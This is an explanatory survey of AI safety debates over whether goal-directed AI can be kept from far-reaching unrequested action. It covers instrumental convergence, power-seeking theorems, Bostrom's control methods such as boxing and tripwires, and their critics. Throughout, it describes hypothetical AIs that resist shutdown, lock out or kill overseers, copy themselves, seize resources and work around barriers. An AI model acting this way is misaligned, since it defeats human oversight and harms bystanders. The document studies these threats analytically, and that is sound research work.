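# Can an AI With a Fixed Goal Be Kept From Far-Reaching Action on Its Own Initiative?

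## What would it mean to limit an AI's initiative?

Limiting an AI's initiative means designing the AI to pursue its goal without taking far-reaching steps that nobody requested. This is part of AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm. A system that is good at finding ways to reach its goal may find some that affect people and places unrelated to its assignment. Researchers have proposed several kinds of limit since the early 2000s, but they disagree about whether any of them would hold in a very capable system.

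### Agents and their targets

Suppose a traveller asks an AI assistant to get her to the airport for a morning flight. The assistant is an *agent*, meaning that it takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions. Its *policy* is the rule that assigns an action to every situation it might meet, such as "if the 6:40 train is running, book it; if not, order a taxi". A programmer could write that policy by hand, and the assistant would follow it without any representation of what the trip is for.

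Most of the debate concerns a different sort of agent, one that ranks outcomes by some quantity or condition, its *optimisation target*, and chooses actions to bring that target about. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, defines an intelligent system in this way, as one that attempts to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. The definition applies whether the system runs on neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.

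No booking guarantees a seat on the plane, so the assistant also needs a way to compare gambles. Economists use a *utility function*, which puts a number on each outcome, and *expected utility*, the average of those numbers weighted by how likely each outcome is. For an action *a*:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*. P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of *o* if the agent takes action *a*, and U(*o*) is the utility of *o*. Suppose the assistant's utility function gives 1,000 points if the traveller boards and subtracts a point for every pound spent. A £10 train with a 90% chance of arriving in time has an expected score of 900 − 10 = 890. A £40 taxi with a 97% chance has an expected score of 970 − 40 = 930, so the assistant orders the taxi. An agent that always picks the option with the highest expected score is a *maximiser*.

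A third option is for the assistant to book the train and also send the airline a false fault report, which holds the plane at the gate for an hour and raises the traveller's chance of boarding to 99%. This scores 990 − 10 = 980, so a maximiser with this target sends the report. Other passengers miss their connections, but that doesn't lower the score because the utility function has no term for them.

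The fault report is an example of *initiative*, an action an AI begins because it serves the target, without being asked for that action. The missed connections are a *nonlocal effect*, an effect outside the place, period and matters that the assigned task concerns. Initiative and nonlocal effects can occur separately. Ordering a taxi when the train breaks down is initiative without a nonlocal effect, and most people would gladly pay for an assistant that did it. If an airport manager tells an AI to ground every plane, the disruption is enormous but the AI has shown no initiative. Safety researchers worry about the combination, in systems with much more reach than a booking assistant.

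### Large effects that people want

The objection to far-reaching action by an AI cannot be the size of its effects alone. Someone who asks an AI for a cancer cure hopes that the cure will spread to every hospital on Earth and save lives for generations. A limit only on the size of the AI's effects would work against that request. *Low impact*, an entry in the online AI-alignment encyclopedia Arbital, describes a disturbing example. An AI told to cure cancer and otherwise change as little as possible might treat the global death rate as something it should leave unchanged, and then act to offset the lives saved so that as many people died each year as before.

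So a designer has to separate the effects that the request covers from the ones it does not, and then decide whether to limit all of the second group or only the bad ones. *Low impact versus low side effects* illustrates this choice by supposing that Venus warms by one degree while an AI works on the cancer cure. An AI built to avoid *bad* side effects would accept the warming, because hardly anyone would give up a cancer cure to prevent it. An AI built for low impact in general might treat the warming as a disaster that matters more than anything that happens to human beings. The first design needs a good deal of information about what people care about, while the second tries to do without that information and can get the priorities absurdly wrong as a result.

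Victoria Krakovna, a researcher who works on side effects, gave a reason for wanting the second in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). Many of the imagined catastrophes are side effects. In the best-known thought experiment, an AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible converts the Earth into paperclips, and the loss of the Earth is incidental to the goal. Krakovna said that human values are complicated and hard to specify, but that a general heuristic such as low impact might capture much of what people do *not* want. On that view, the designer could prevent the worst outcomes long before anyone had written down what a good outcome is.

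### The two sides

One side of the debate holds that a defined goal will drive a capable AI to large-scale action whatever its makers intend. Omohundro argued for something close to this at a conference, using the seemingly harmless example of a chess-playing robot. Unless its designers take great care, Omohundro said, the robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. A later blog post, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016), argues that a robot whose goal is good chess should try to stay on because it can't play chess when it is off. Omohundro recalled expecting listeners to accept this and start work on safe designs, but some of them stood up red in the face.

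This side also doubts that safeguards would work. Omohundro argued that if a system could better serve its goal by changing its own software, it will treat any barrier to that change as another problem to solve. If engineers locked it out of its own code, it might build a separate program to run the computations it cannot run itself. Blocking each such workaround as it turned up seemed hopeless to him.

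The other side holds that designers can keep the goal and the powers small. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* sets out the case for a certain kind of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning an AI with competence across most fields. A task-directed AGI carries out a series of orders from people, and it can complete each order with a bounded amount of effort. Once it has painted the one car pink, it has finished, and extra effort earns it nothing. Several advantages follow if the design works:

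- The AI needs only as much power as the job takes, so its makers can withhold the rest.
- It can put questions to its users before and during the work.
- Its makers have to describe one job safely done, which may be easier than describing everything people value.

Other critics doubt that the chess robot resembles real software. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, expresses this doubt in its title. An ordinary chess program searches only through board positions, which do not include its own power cable. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that people will change the algorithms whenever an AI makes decisions they dislike, and that it is hard to picture how an AI would come to lock its makers out. *Superintelligence 13*, an online reading-group guide, reproduces his remarks and also quotes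 the reviewer Brian Clegg, who wanted more attention to cruder remedies, up to shutting down the power station.

The two sides are closer than this suggests. Omohundro claims only that the dangerous tendencies appear unless designers counteract them, and Arbital claims only that tasks might bring the problem down from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". They disagree about what happens when a capable agent is given a limit. If the agent keeps searching for the best route to its target, the limit is just another obstacle, and a good enough search finds a way around it. The other side hopes for an AI that never looks for the far-reaching plan at all. Arbital's *Limited AGI* tells designers "don't run the search", rather than running it and trying to make sure the result is safe.

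### Where the question came from

Both the fear and the hope appear in one of the field's early documents, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), asked what task people should give a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. He answered that the AI should first work out what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were.

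The phrase "invariant optimization target" comes from this essay. It means a target that stays the same while a system rewrites its own code, and it occurs in a list of ways to wipe out the human species. One way is to build a self-modifying system that does *not* keep such a target, for example by directed evolution. Another is to build a system that does keep its target, when the programmers have misunderstood what that target will lead to. Yudkowsky therefore did not regard a fixed target as dangerous in itself. He counted the ability to hold a well-specified target steady among the requirements for a safe AI. He treated this as relatively straightforward, and finding a target that does not kill everyone as the hard part. In his example, an AI trained to make humans smile might end up with a utility function that it can satisfy by covering the solar system in tiny smiley faces.

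Yudkowsky also wrote restraint into the proposal. If a young AI finds human wishes too chaotic to extrapolate, it should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down in an orderly way, rather than guess. Yudkowsky guessed that the finished system should give civilisation "emergency first aid" and leave people to decide their future for themselves. An AI with power over the whole planet and instructions to do only a little with it is an odd combination, and much of the later literature is about whether anyone could build it.

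Four years later, Omohundro (2008) turned the fear into a general argument in *The Basic AI Drives*, reasoning that harmless goals do not make an AI system harmless. The paper describes "drives" that should appear in sufficiently advanced systems of any design, including self-improvement, self-protection, acquiring resources and protecting the system's own utility function. Omohundro defined a drive only as a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it, so the term does not imply hunger or ambition.

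The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary for the remedies in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom started from a familiar difficulty in economics, that of a sponsor who hires someone and cannot be sure that the person will do what the sponsor wants. A developer has the same difficulty with an AI, and Bostrom called this the control problem. The remedies fall into two groups. *Capability control* restricts what the AI can do. As *Superintelligence 13* summarises the chapter, a developer might:

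- cut the AI off from the outside world ("boxing");
- arrange its surroundings so that cooperation pays;
- hold back its abilities or its information ("stunting");
- set hidden tests that shut it down if it crosses a line ("tripwires").

*Motivation selection* shapes what an AI is motivated to do. EA Forum's *Motivation selection method* lists four varieties. Domesticity, the closest to the present question, gives the AI modest ambitions within a narrow domain. A developer could instead specify the AI's values directly, or enhance a system that already has humanlike motives. Indirect normativity gives the AI a procedure for working out its values, as in Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal.

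Bostrom also sorted advanced AI systems into four types, which *Superintelligence 15*, another guide in the same series, lists with page references. An *oracle* only answers questions; a pocket calculator is a very narrow one. A *genie* carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next. A *sovereign* acts on its own in the world, possibly to pursue long-range objectives. A *tool* has no goals of its own, like ordinary software, and leaves action to people.

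These types differ in how far the system acts from goals and how much say people keep while it does so. They are less a scale of power than their names suggest. According to the guide, an AI that did an office job without supervision would count as a sovereign, and so would any human being, if humans were artificial. Bostrom thought the line between genies and sovereigns was a fine one. A genie ordered to end world hunger, for example, would have to decide a great deal for itself. Bostrom also held that each type could more or less imitate the others, so choosing among them determines how people keep control but has little bearing on what the system could ultimately do.

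### Four places to put a limit

Some later proposals don't fit neatly into either of Bostrom's two groups. Arbital lists bounded tasks, mild optimisation, low impact and limited powers as separate research problems. It classes bounded tasks and low impact as hybrids, because each shapes what the AI tries to do and thereby restricts how much it does. A designer can use any of the four to limit an AI, and could use all of them on the airport assistant.

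A limit on the *goal* gives the assistant a target it can fully meet by booking one suitable ride. A limit on the *strength of optimisation* keeps the same target but has the assistant settle for an adequate plan instead of searching for the best one. A limit on the *effects* penalises the assistant for changes to the world beyond the trip itself, such as a plane that leaves an hour late. A limit on the *powers* lets the assistant buy a train ticket or order a taxi but not contact the airline.

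## Why would an AI with a small goal do anything large?

In Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, Yudkowsky uses a scene from a Disney cartoon to test whether a small goal keeps an AI's actions small, and concludes that it doesn't if the AI maximises expected utility. A small goal looks like the easiest way to limit an AI because, for example, the airport assistant should have nothing left to gain by interfering with the airline once it has booked one suitable ride.

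### A cauldron that is never certainly full

Mickey Mouse, as a sorcerer's apprentice, orders an enchanted broomstick to fill a cauldron, and the broomstick goes on fetching water until the workshop floods. Yudkowsky wasn't sure whether the cartoon broomstick had a time limit, so he adds one. The cauldron has to be full at 1pm, and the broomstick ranks outcomes by a very simple utility function:

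U(*o*) = 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full at 1pm in outcome *o*, and 0 otherwise

This target concerns only one cauldron and nothing that happens after 1pm, and the score can't go above 1 however much water the broomstick brings. It therefore looks like a *task*, which Arbital defines as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible with a limited amount of space, time and effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is not a task, because every extra paperclip anywhere in the universe adds to the score.

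But the broomstick chooses by *expected* utility. When the only possible scores are 1 and 0, the expected utility of a plan equals the probability that the cauldron will be full, and that probability stays below 1. The broomstick's camera may be faulty, or a memory error may have left it with a false record of the last bucket. Statisticians have a principle for such cases, Cromwell's rule, under which nobody should give a matter of fact a probability of exactly 1. So even when the cauldron looks full, another bucket makes it slightly more probable that it is full, and a maximiser takes any improvement, however slight. Yudkowsky describes an endless series of policies, each more laborious than the one before and each with a higher expected utility:

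E[U | π₁] < E[U | π₂] < E[U | π₃] < …

No policy in this series is the best one, so the broomstick puts in as much effort as it can.

Suppose, for illustration, that when the water first reaches the line, the broomstick assigns a probability of 0.001 to the cauldron not being full. Suppose also that each further action, such as adding another bucket, checking the water line again or testing the camera, halves that probability. The first such action raises expected utility from 0.999 to 0.9995, and the next raises it to 0.99975. In general, the *n*th action gains 0.001/2ⁿ, which shrinks quickly but never reaches zero, so the broomstick never stops.

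The extra actions need not involve water. After a few checks, most of the remaining doubt may come from somewhere else, such as the chance that Mickey changes his mind and empties the cauldron at noon. If that chance is 1 in 2,000, locking him out of the workshop gains up to 0.0005, as much as the first check did. The utility function has no term for Mickey, and yet the best plan now includes an action against him. (In the cartoon he does try to destroy the broomstick, which repairs itself and builds helpers that go on pouring.)

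Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, makes the same argument about an AI with the goal of making 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use spare resources to check that there are 32 and that they all meet the specification. It could then keep repeating the tests in case the earlier ones were mistaken, and acquire more resources to do so. *Superintelligence 12*, part of a reading-group series on Bostrom's later book, describes the case with ten paperclips and classes it as "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI turns most of the available resources into infrastructure for its goal at humanity's expense. Lowering the number doesn't help, because the AI still can't be certain that it has made the right number.

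The argument depends on the AI being a maximiser. A satisficer that accepted any plan with at least a 95% chance of a full cauldron could stop once a bucket or two had reached that threshold, but it would also accept a plan that flooded the workshop.

### What if every action has a cost?

Real actions use up time, energy and money, and a maximiser that counts these as losses will eventually stop. Bostrom allows for this in his paperclip case, where the AI keeps testing only if testing uses up nothing that matters to its goal and no other action has a higher expected utility.

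Suppose, then, that the designer subtracts 0.00001 from the broomstick's score for every action it takes after the water reaches the line. With the same invented numbers as before:

| Further action | Doubt left | Gain in probability | Gain after the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.00049 |
| 2 | 0.00025 | 0.00025 | 0.00024 |
| 3 | 0.000125 | 0.000125 | 0.000115 |
| 4 | 0.0000625 | 0.0000625 | 0.0000525 |
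| 5 | 0.0000313 | 0.0000313 | 0.0000213 |
| 6 | 0.0000156 | 0.0000156 | 0.0000056 |
| 7 | 0.0000078 | 0.0000078 | −0.0000022 |

The penalty for a seventh action is larger than the gain, so the broomstick stops after six. People leaving the house do roughly the same when they try the door handle once or twice and go to work, knowing the door might still be open. A second job has the same effect as a penalty, since the broomstick would leave the cauldron as soon as sweeping the floor was worth more than another check.

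This is a good reply to the claim that a maximiser must go on for ever, but a much weaker one to the worry about large effects, because the charge limits how *many* actions the broomstick takes without limiting how much each one does. Suppose the broomstick can also enchant a hundred other broomsticks to guard and refill the cauldron, and that this counts as one action and cuts the doubt from 0.001 to 0.000001. Six ordinary checks gain about 0.000984 and incur charges of 0.00006, for a net gain of 0.000924. The enchantment gains 0.000999 and incurs a charge of 0.00001, for a net gain of 0.000989, so a maximiser chooses the enchantment. It then stops, since no further action is worth the charge, while the hundred other broomsticks flood the building.

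The charge even makes delegation more attractive. Without it, the enchantment beats six checks by about 0.000015. With it, the lead grows to about 0.000065, because the charge falls on doing things one at a time. A more careful designer would charge for the helpers' work too, but then the AI would have a reason to use any helper whose work wasn't counted. This is a practical concern with software, since a program can start a copy of itself with a single command.

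A penalty for effort or electricity covers only what the broomstick uses, not the damage the flood does to the workshop owner. To prevent the flood, the designer would have to include other people's losses in the penalty. That would require some way to measure those losses for every plan the AI might come up with, which is far harder than metering electricity.

In Bostrom's most extreme example, a superintelligence cares only about what happens within one small region, such as its home planet. It would still have reasons to gather resources from the rest of the universe. It could use them to build computers that work out better ways of running the region, and to build stronger defences around it. To collect these resources, it could send out a *von Neumann probe*, a spacecraft that lands somewhere, builds copies of itself from local material and sends them on. The AI would need to build only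 one successful probe to start this process, so a small action could have an enormous effect.

Bostrom argues that diminishing returns might not stop this expansion, because gathering more resources would also take less and less effort. In the cauldron example, if the charge starts at 0.00001 and halves with every action, just as the doubt does, each gain remains fifty times as large as its charge, so the broomstick always has another action worth taking. Bostrom also considers an agent that discounts the future, so that resources gained in a hundred million years count for almost nothing today. It would keep expanding too, because the effort of launching a probe at that date would be discounted by the same factor.

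In Bostrom's account, the resources needed for expansion do stop some agents. An agent that lacks the technology to expand efficiently may find that expansion isn't worth the effort. One that arrives late may find that its rivals have already taken everything within reach. An AI that is unsure whether it has powerful rivals faces strategic questions that Bostrom leaves open. So these demands restrain weak systems and systems with strong competitors. They are least dependable as a restraint on an AI far more capable than everything around it, the case that worries safety researchers most.

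### Why different goals favour the same means

The locked workshop door is an example of *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that the same means serve very different goals. An agent pursues an *instrumental* goal for the sake of something else and a *final* goal for its own sake. In Bostrom's version, some instrumental goals would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

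In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) extends the chess robot example with a utility function that rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. If the robot expects a particular roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill that person, and nothing in its utility function counts against murder. The robot could also protect its goal against local damage by placing copies of itself elsewhere and by building "proxy agents", separate systems that promote the same goal.

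The robot would also resist an upgrade that taught it to value draughts as well as chess, because it would then play less chess. It could use money to buy chess books and lessons, and more computing power to search further ahead, so it would have a reason to rob banks and break into other people's machines. It would also gain from using its resources more efficiently and redesigning itself, and the sooner it made these improvements, the longer it would benefit.

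Bostrom sorts the common means into five categories: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Self-preservation may matter little for any one copy of software that can copy itself, so long as some system with the same goal carries on.

The chess robot's goal is open-ended, since there is always another game to win. A critic could accept everything Omohundro wrote about it and still expect a robot told to win *one* game to be harmless. The examples of the cauldron and the 32 paperclips are meant to answer that objection by showing how uncertainty can turn a goal with a maximum score into one that always rewards a little more effort. An AI with such a goal then has much the same reasons as the chess robot to protect itself and acquire resources, though it gains far less from each further step.

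Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, including counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. He calls this the *orthogonality thesis*, and by intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. If he is right, an AI clever enough to outwit its makers would not necessarily see that chess is not worth a human life, as many people first assume it would. The thesis is about which minds are possible and does not establish that developers are likely to build such a mind.

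Bostrom and Omohundro both allow exceptions. Bostrom points out that an agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. Intelligence can also stop being useful, as it does for the young sea squirt, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. Omohundro suggests that a very poor system might accept payment to change its goals, and that a criminal one might agree to adopt law-abiding goals to stay out of prison. As remedies, he proposes cooperative goals for AI systems, and laws and enforcement like those that restrain human sociopaths.

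### Would a real AI pursue its goal this hard?

Every agent in this section so far has been a maximiser. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2022) argues that real systems may not be maximisers. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a danger to humanity's survival or its long-term future.) A system can tend to bring about some outcome without taking every effective opportunity to do so. Grace calls such systems *pseudo-agents* and notes that every physical system with goals, including people, is one, because exact maximisation takes more computation than is feasible.

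The question then is how close a system comes. Grace imagines a range of machines for keeping a room at 68 degrees, from an ordinary thermostat, to one that also opens and shuts the windows, to a system that pays for research, influences the surrounding culture and builds a mining empire. Near the thermostat end are *weak* pseudo-agents, which raise the chance of an outcome without searching for new ways to achieve it. A household robot, for example, could run on a huge number of rules such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". It might tidy a house reliably for years, but nothing in it would lead it to look for a stranger way of doing so.

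A broomstick that followed the rule "if the water is below the line, fetch a bucket; otherwise stand still" would be harmless. The cauldron argument would not apply to it, because it would not be calculating the probability that the cauldron is full and fetching more buckets to raise that probability. Plenty of ordinary software works this way.

Defenders of the original argument answer that people will also want AI for jobs nobody knows how to do. A programmer can write rules for tidying a house because people already know how to tidy one, but nobody can write rules for preventing every disease. A system that reliably prevented every disease would have to find methods its makers had not thought of, and some effective methods involve acquiring resources or manipulating people. It could find these without being a perfect maximiser. I think this reply succeeds, but it changes the argument somewhat,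 because the danger now comes from the difficulty of the goal rather than from merely having one. An AI that only fills cauldrons doesn't need to search widely, because filling a cauldron is easy.

Omohundro argued in his conference talk that a weak pseudo-agent would not stay weak, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, paying for each leg and never ending up better off. A system that can examine its own design has a reason to remove such flaws, and Omohundro expected it to become something close to a maximiser.

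Grace accepts that there is some pressure on an AI to become a maximiser but doubts that it reliably produces one. For example, a system might prefer apples to bananas, rate bananas equal to oranges, prefer oranges to pears, and prefer pears to apples. These preferences form a circle, and they still do if the system tries to fix them by rating oranges equal to pears. The pressure may also be too weak to matter within any given period. Bostrom similarly concedes that an agent loses little by keeping its inconsistencies if it never expects to meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit them. The pressure therefore probably varies from one job to another, since an AI that trades on financial markets all day meets far more parties that could exploit its inconsistencies than a household robot does.

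Grace, however, expects that if strong maximisers tend to cause damage, customers will choose systems that do most of what they want without it. Similarly, employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in ways nobody foresaw. Grace admits that the market would still supply more goal-seeking than is good for society, because part of the damage falls on people other than the customers.

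Two more of Grace's objections concern time and difficulty. A chess player who cares most about winning her current timed game should not spend that time gathering resources to invest in better chess. Long-range schemes need long-range goals, and people seldom plan a hundred years ahead, so developers may have little reason to build AIs that do. The usual answer is that a horizon of a few years could be long enough, if a very capable AI could gain control in less than that. Grace also says that control of the universe would help with the search for romance if it took no effort or resources, but it would take so much of both that nobody looking for a partner considers it. Taking over would presumably be easier for an advanced AI than for a person, but it would have to be easy enough to beat every ordinary way of reaching the AI's goal. Neither side has settled how easy it would be.

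### Useful power and pursued power

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the step from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. Thorstad separates three claims:

- *Goal Realization*: some things, such as power, would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
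- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Bostrom's thesis moves from the first claim to the second, but the fear of disaster depends on the third, and there is a gap between the second and the third. Hardly anyone who wants a salary, for example, also wants to rule the world. Thorstad gives the example of robbing a bank. The money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not do it even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too.

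The broomstick has no such scruples because its utility function covers only the cauldron. Thorstad's objection is therefore strongest against the assumption that future AIs will have goals that simple. The assumption made sense when people expected programmers to type in a goal and the machine to take it literally. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing and are much better at interpreting instructions. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. He also asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research, a plan that the computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined for such a machine. GPT-4o refused and gave moral reasons.

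The exchange is good evidence that the model knows what people would find monstrous, but much weaker evidence about how an AI would act during a long and difficult job, when the harmful step is less obvious and nobody is asking about it. The orthogonality thesis also allows for an AI that understands human morality but gives it no weight. Thorstad can fairly respond that such an AI being possible doesn't make it likely, and that anyone who predicts catastrophe has to show why training would produce it.

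In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) takes a position between the two camps. Tarsney observes that Thorstad mainly criticises the arguments for power-seeking and doesn't show that AIs will refrain from it. In a formal analysis, Tarsney finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for most goals, though the analysis assumes that agents maximise expected utility and so doesn't answer Grace. But the claim often fails to predict what an agent will choose. If an AI must choose between more money and better information, which one gives it more power depends on its goal, so an observer who doesn't know the goal can't say which it will take. The claim predicts choices better when one option offers a good chance of near-absolute power, because control over almost everything is useful for almost any goal.

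## What do the theorems about fixed goals prove?

The case for instrumental convergence began with stories about chess robots and broomsticks, and critics could answer that a real AI would behave differently. Several researchers have since built mathematical models in which an agent with a fixed goal provably takes resources, avoids shutdown or causes a catastrophe. Critics mostly dispute the assumptions of these models rather than the proofs.

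### Taking what the agent does not value

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a model to test the hope that a powerful AI with no interest in human affairs would ignore humanity. The model divides the universe into regions, each in some state. At every step the agent chooses an action for each region and splits its resources among the regions. Some actions need resources and others produce them. The agent scores the final state of each region and always follows the strategy with the highest total score.

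Suppose the agent is indifferent to one region, so that every state there scores the same. The region may still offer a "cheap lunch", a plan that returns all the resources it borrows and at some point yields more. Solar panels are an example, since they take energy to build and later pay it back. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three things:

- Taking a cheap lunch from such a region costs the agent nothing, provided the plan borrows only resources that its other plans leave spare.
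- If the extra resources allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could get without them, every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region.
- This remains true for an agent that does value the region, if the improvement elsewhere is larger than the most that the region's state could matter to it.

Their example is a toy world called the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of 0s and 1s. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and releases one unit of energy, and it can spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, and it may value them more in some regions than in others. Suppose that its own region reads 0000, with each 1 worth a point, and that people live in a region that reads 1010. The best strategy depends on how much the agent values a 1 in the people's region (X marks a burnt bit):

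| Value of a 1 in the people's region | Agent's region at the end | People's region at the end | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1111 | XXXX | 4 |
| 0.4 | 1111 | XXXX | 4 |
| 0.6 | 111X | 1X1X | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1XXX | 1111 | 21 |

If the agent left the people's region alone, it could score only 2 points in its own region, by burning two of its bits to set the other two. An agent that values the people's region a little still strips it, and one that values it a lot rebuilds it. However much the agent values the region, people who liked the pattern 1010 there lose it.

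The theorems apply only where taking resources helps an agent achieve its goal, and whether it would on Earth is a question about physics and technology. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that it would. A square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day, and the plant and animal matter on it stores about ten times that amount. Richer supplies in space wouldn't protect the Earth, because an agent could take both. It would trade with people only as long as it gained more from trade than from force. But the model also assumes that the agent literally maximises, which they concede is intractable in any realistic environment. The model can't be used to predict when a more limited system would start to behave this way.

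Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds the results about indifferent agents unsurprising. He compares their indifference to his own lack of concern for the welfare of coffee beans, which he grinds every morning. If an agent does value the human region, he argues, its designers set that value and could set it high. He also suggests multiplying each action's score by the agent's estimate of the probability that people would judge the action not to be catastrophic.

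The last row of the table is a partial reply to the first suggestion, because a high value helps only if the agent's idea of a good region matches the inhabitants'. The patch has a similar weakness, because a maximiser looks for the action with the highest adjusted score, which may be one whose estimate is badly wrong. Thorstad can fairly answer that both replies go beyond the theorems, since the model doesn't show that designers would get the value or the estimate wrong.

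### Why most goals favour staying switched on

In the doctoral thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) asks how many goals would lead an agent to seek power. The thesis includes *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, a much-discussed 2021 paper that Turner wrote with four colleagues. The model is a *Markov decision process*, a set of states with rules for how each action moves the agent from one state to another. A *reward function* gives every state a number, and the agent follows a policy that collects as much reward as possible.

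In a small example, an agent can either accept shutdown or stay on. If it stays on, it can then go to a library or a garden, where it remains forever.

```
start ──┬── accept shutdown ─── off
        │
        └── stay on ──┬── library
                      └── garden
```

Suppose the three endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six possible orders:

| Off | Library | Garden | Best first move |
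|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Accept shutdown |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Accept shutdown |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Stay on |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Stay on |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Stay on |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Stay on |

Staying on is best for four of the six goals, although none of them rewards survival itself. Staying on leads to more endings than shutdown does, so the best ending is more likely to be among them. If staying on led to 999 endings instead of two, shutdown would be best for only one goal in a thousand.

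Turner proves the general result by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes shutdown best, exchanging its rewards for "off" and "library" produces a function that makes staying on best. Every function that makes shutdown best has a partner of this kind, so such functions can't outnumber those that make staying on best. "Most goals" therefore means at least half of the rearrangements of any given reward function, and the majority grows with the number of endings. The proof requires the larger branch to contain a copy of the smaller one.

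The thesis also gives power a number, based on how well an agent in a given state could do across many different goals:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

V\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent could collect from state *s* onwards, and R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* already, which the agent can't affect. E is the average over reward functions. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, "off" has a power of 1/2, and the state where the agent can choose between the library and the garden has a power of 2/3. With *n* endings to choose from, the power is *n*/(*n* + 1).

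The advantage of staying on depends on γ. An agent with γ = 0 counts only the next moment's reward, so it would compare only two states, "off" and "on and undecided", and staying on would have no advantage. Turner's broadest result on shutdown concerns the opposite extreme, an agent that maximises only its average reward over unlimited time. For example, if Pac-Man walks into a ghost, the game stops on one final screen, while turning away keeps thousands of other endings possible. Most reward functions therefore favour turning away, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

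None of this shows that an optimal agent would try to take over the world. Keeping options open can even mean avoiding damage. Turner's results suggest that under most optimal policies, a robot in a room with a vase would not smash it straight away. The further claim that agents would grab resources rests on an informal comparison between what an agent could reach with $1,000 and two months and what it could reach with $1,000,000 and two years. Turner calls the conclusion speculation and leaves open whether power-seeking agents would disempower others. In some environments, most reward functions do not justify the detour needed to gain power.

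The 2021 theorems also apply only to perfectly optimal agents that can observe everything. A later chapter extends them to "retargetable" agents, which need not be maximisers but whose choices can be redirected by changing some setting such as the reward function. For example, if one box holds one card and another holds two, an agent that picks one of the three cards at random has a two-in-three chance of taking it from the fuller box.

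### Do random goals tell us anything about real ones?

Thorstad mainly objects that Turner's theorem counts goals as if nobody had chosen them. Most arrangements of letters are gibberish, but we can't infer much from that about what an author will write. Turner accepts that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and the later chapter also covers cases in which only some reward functions are plausible. A defender can add that designers may try to give an AI a good goal and fail. If the AI could then end up with almost any goal, the behaviour that most goals favour becomes relevant again. Thorstad replies that anyone who believes this has to argue for it separately, because the theorem doesn't show it. In 2026 Thorstad reached a similar conclusion about the leading defences of instrumental convergence in general.

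In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent called Sia has random goals, and uses standard decision theory to work out what follows. Sia turns out to be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that lead to more choices later.

These biases can conflict. Replying to readers online, Gallow explained that Sia leans towards an option-rich choice because more of its possible plans begin there, but away from it because the result is harder to predict. Gallow had "no idea" which bias would be stronger in a particular case. The conflict doesn't arise in the tree above because the result of every move there is certain. In the published analysis, the odds that Sia will protect itself are no better than even.

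Gallow said the weakest point of the analysis is how it assigns probabilities to desires. It treats Sia's satisfaction with each possible world as independent of its satisfaction with every other. Real goals are rarely like that, since an agent that wants paperclips will value a world with 999,999 of them almost as much as a world with a million. Turner's swaps raise a similar doubt, because exchanging the rewards for "off" and "library" can turn a sensible goal into one that nobody would write or train. Gallow's low odds on survival and Turner's majority of goals that favor staying on therefore both depend on an idea of a typical goal that may not match the goals of actual systems.

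Turner's theorem applies easily to shutdown because shutdown leaves only one possible ending. In Tarsney's example of a choice between money and information, the endings possible under one option need not include a copy of those possible under the other, so the theorem can't be used to compare them.

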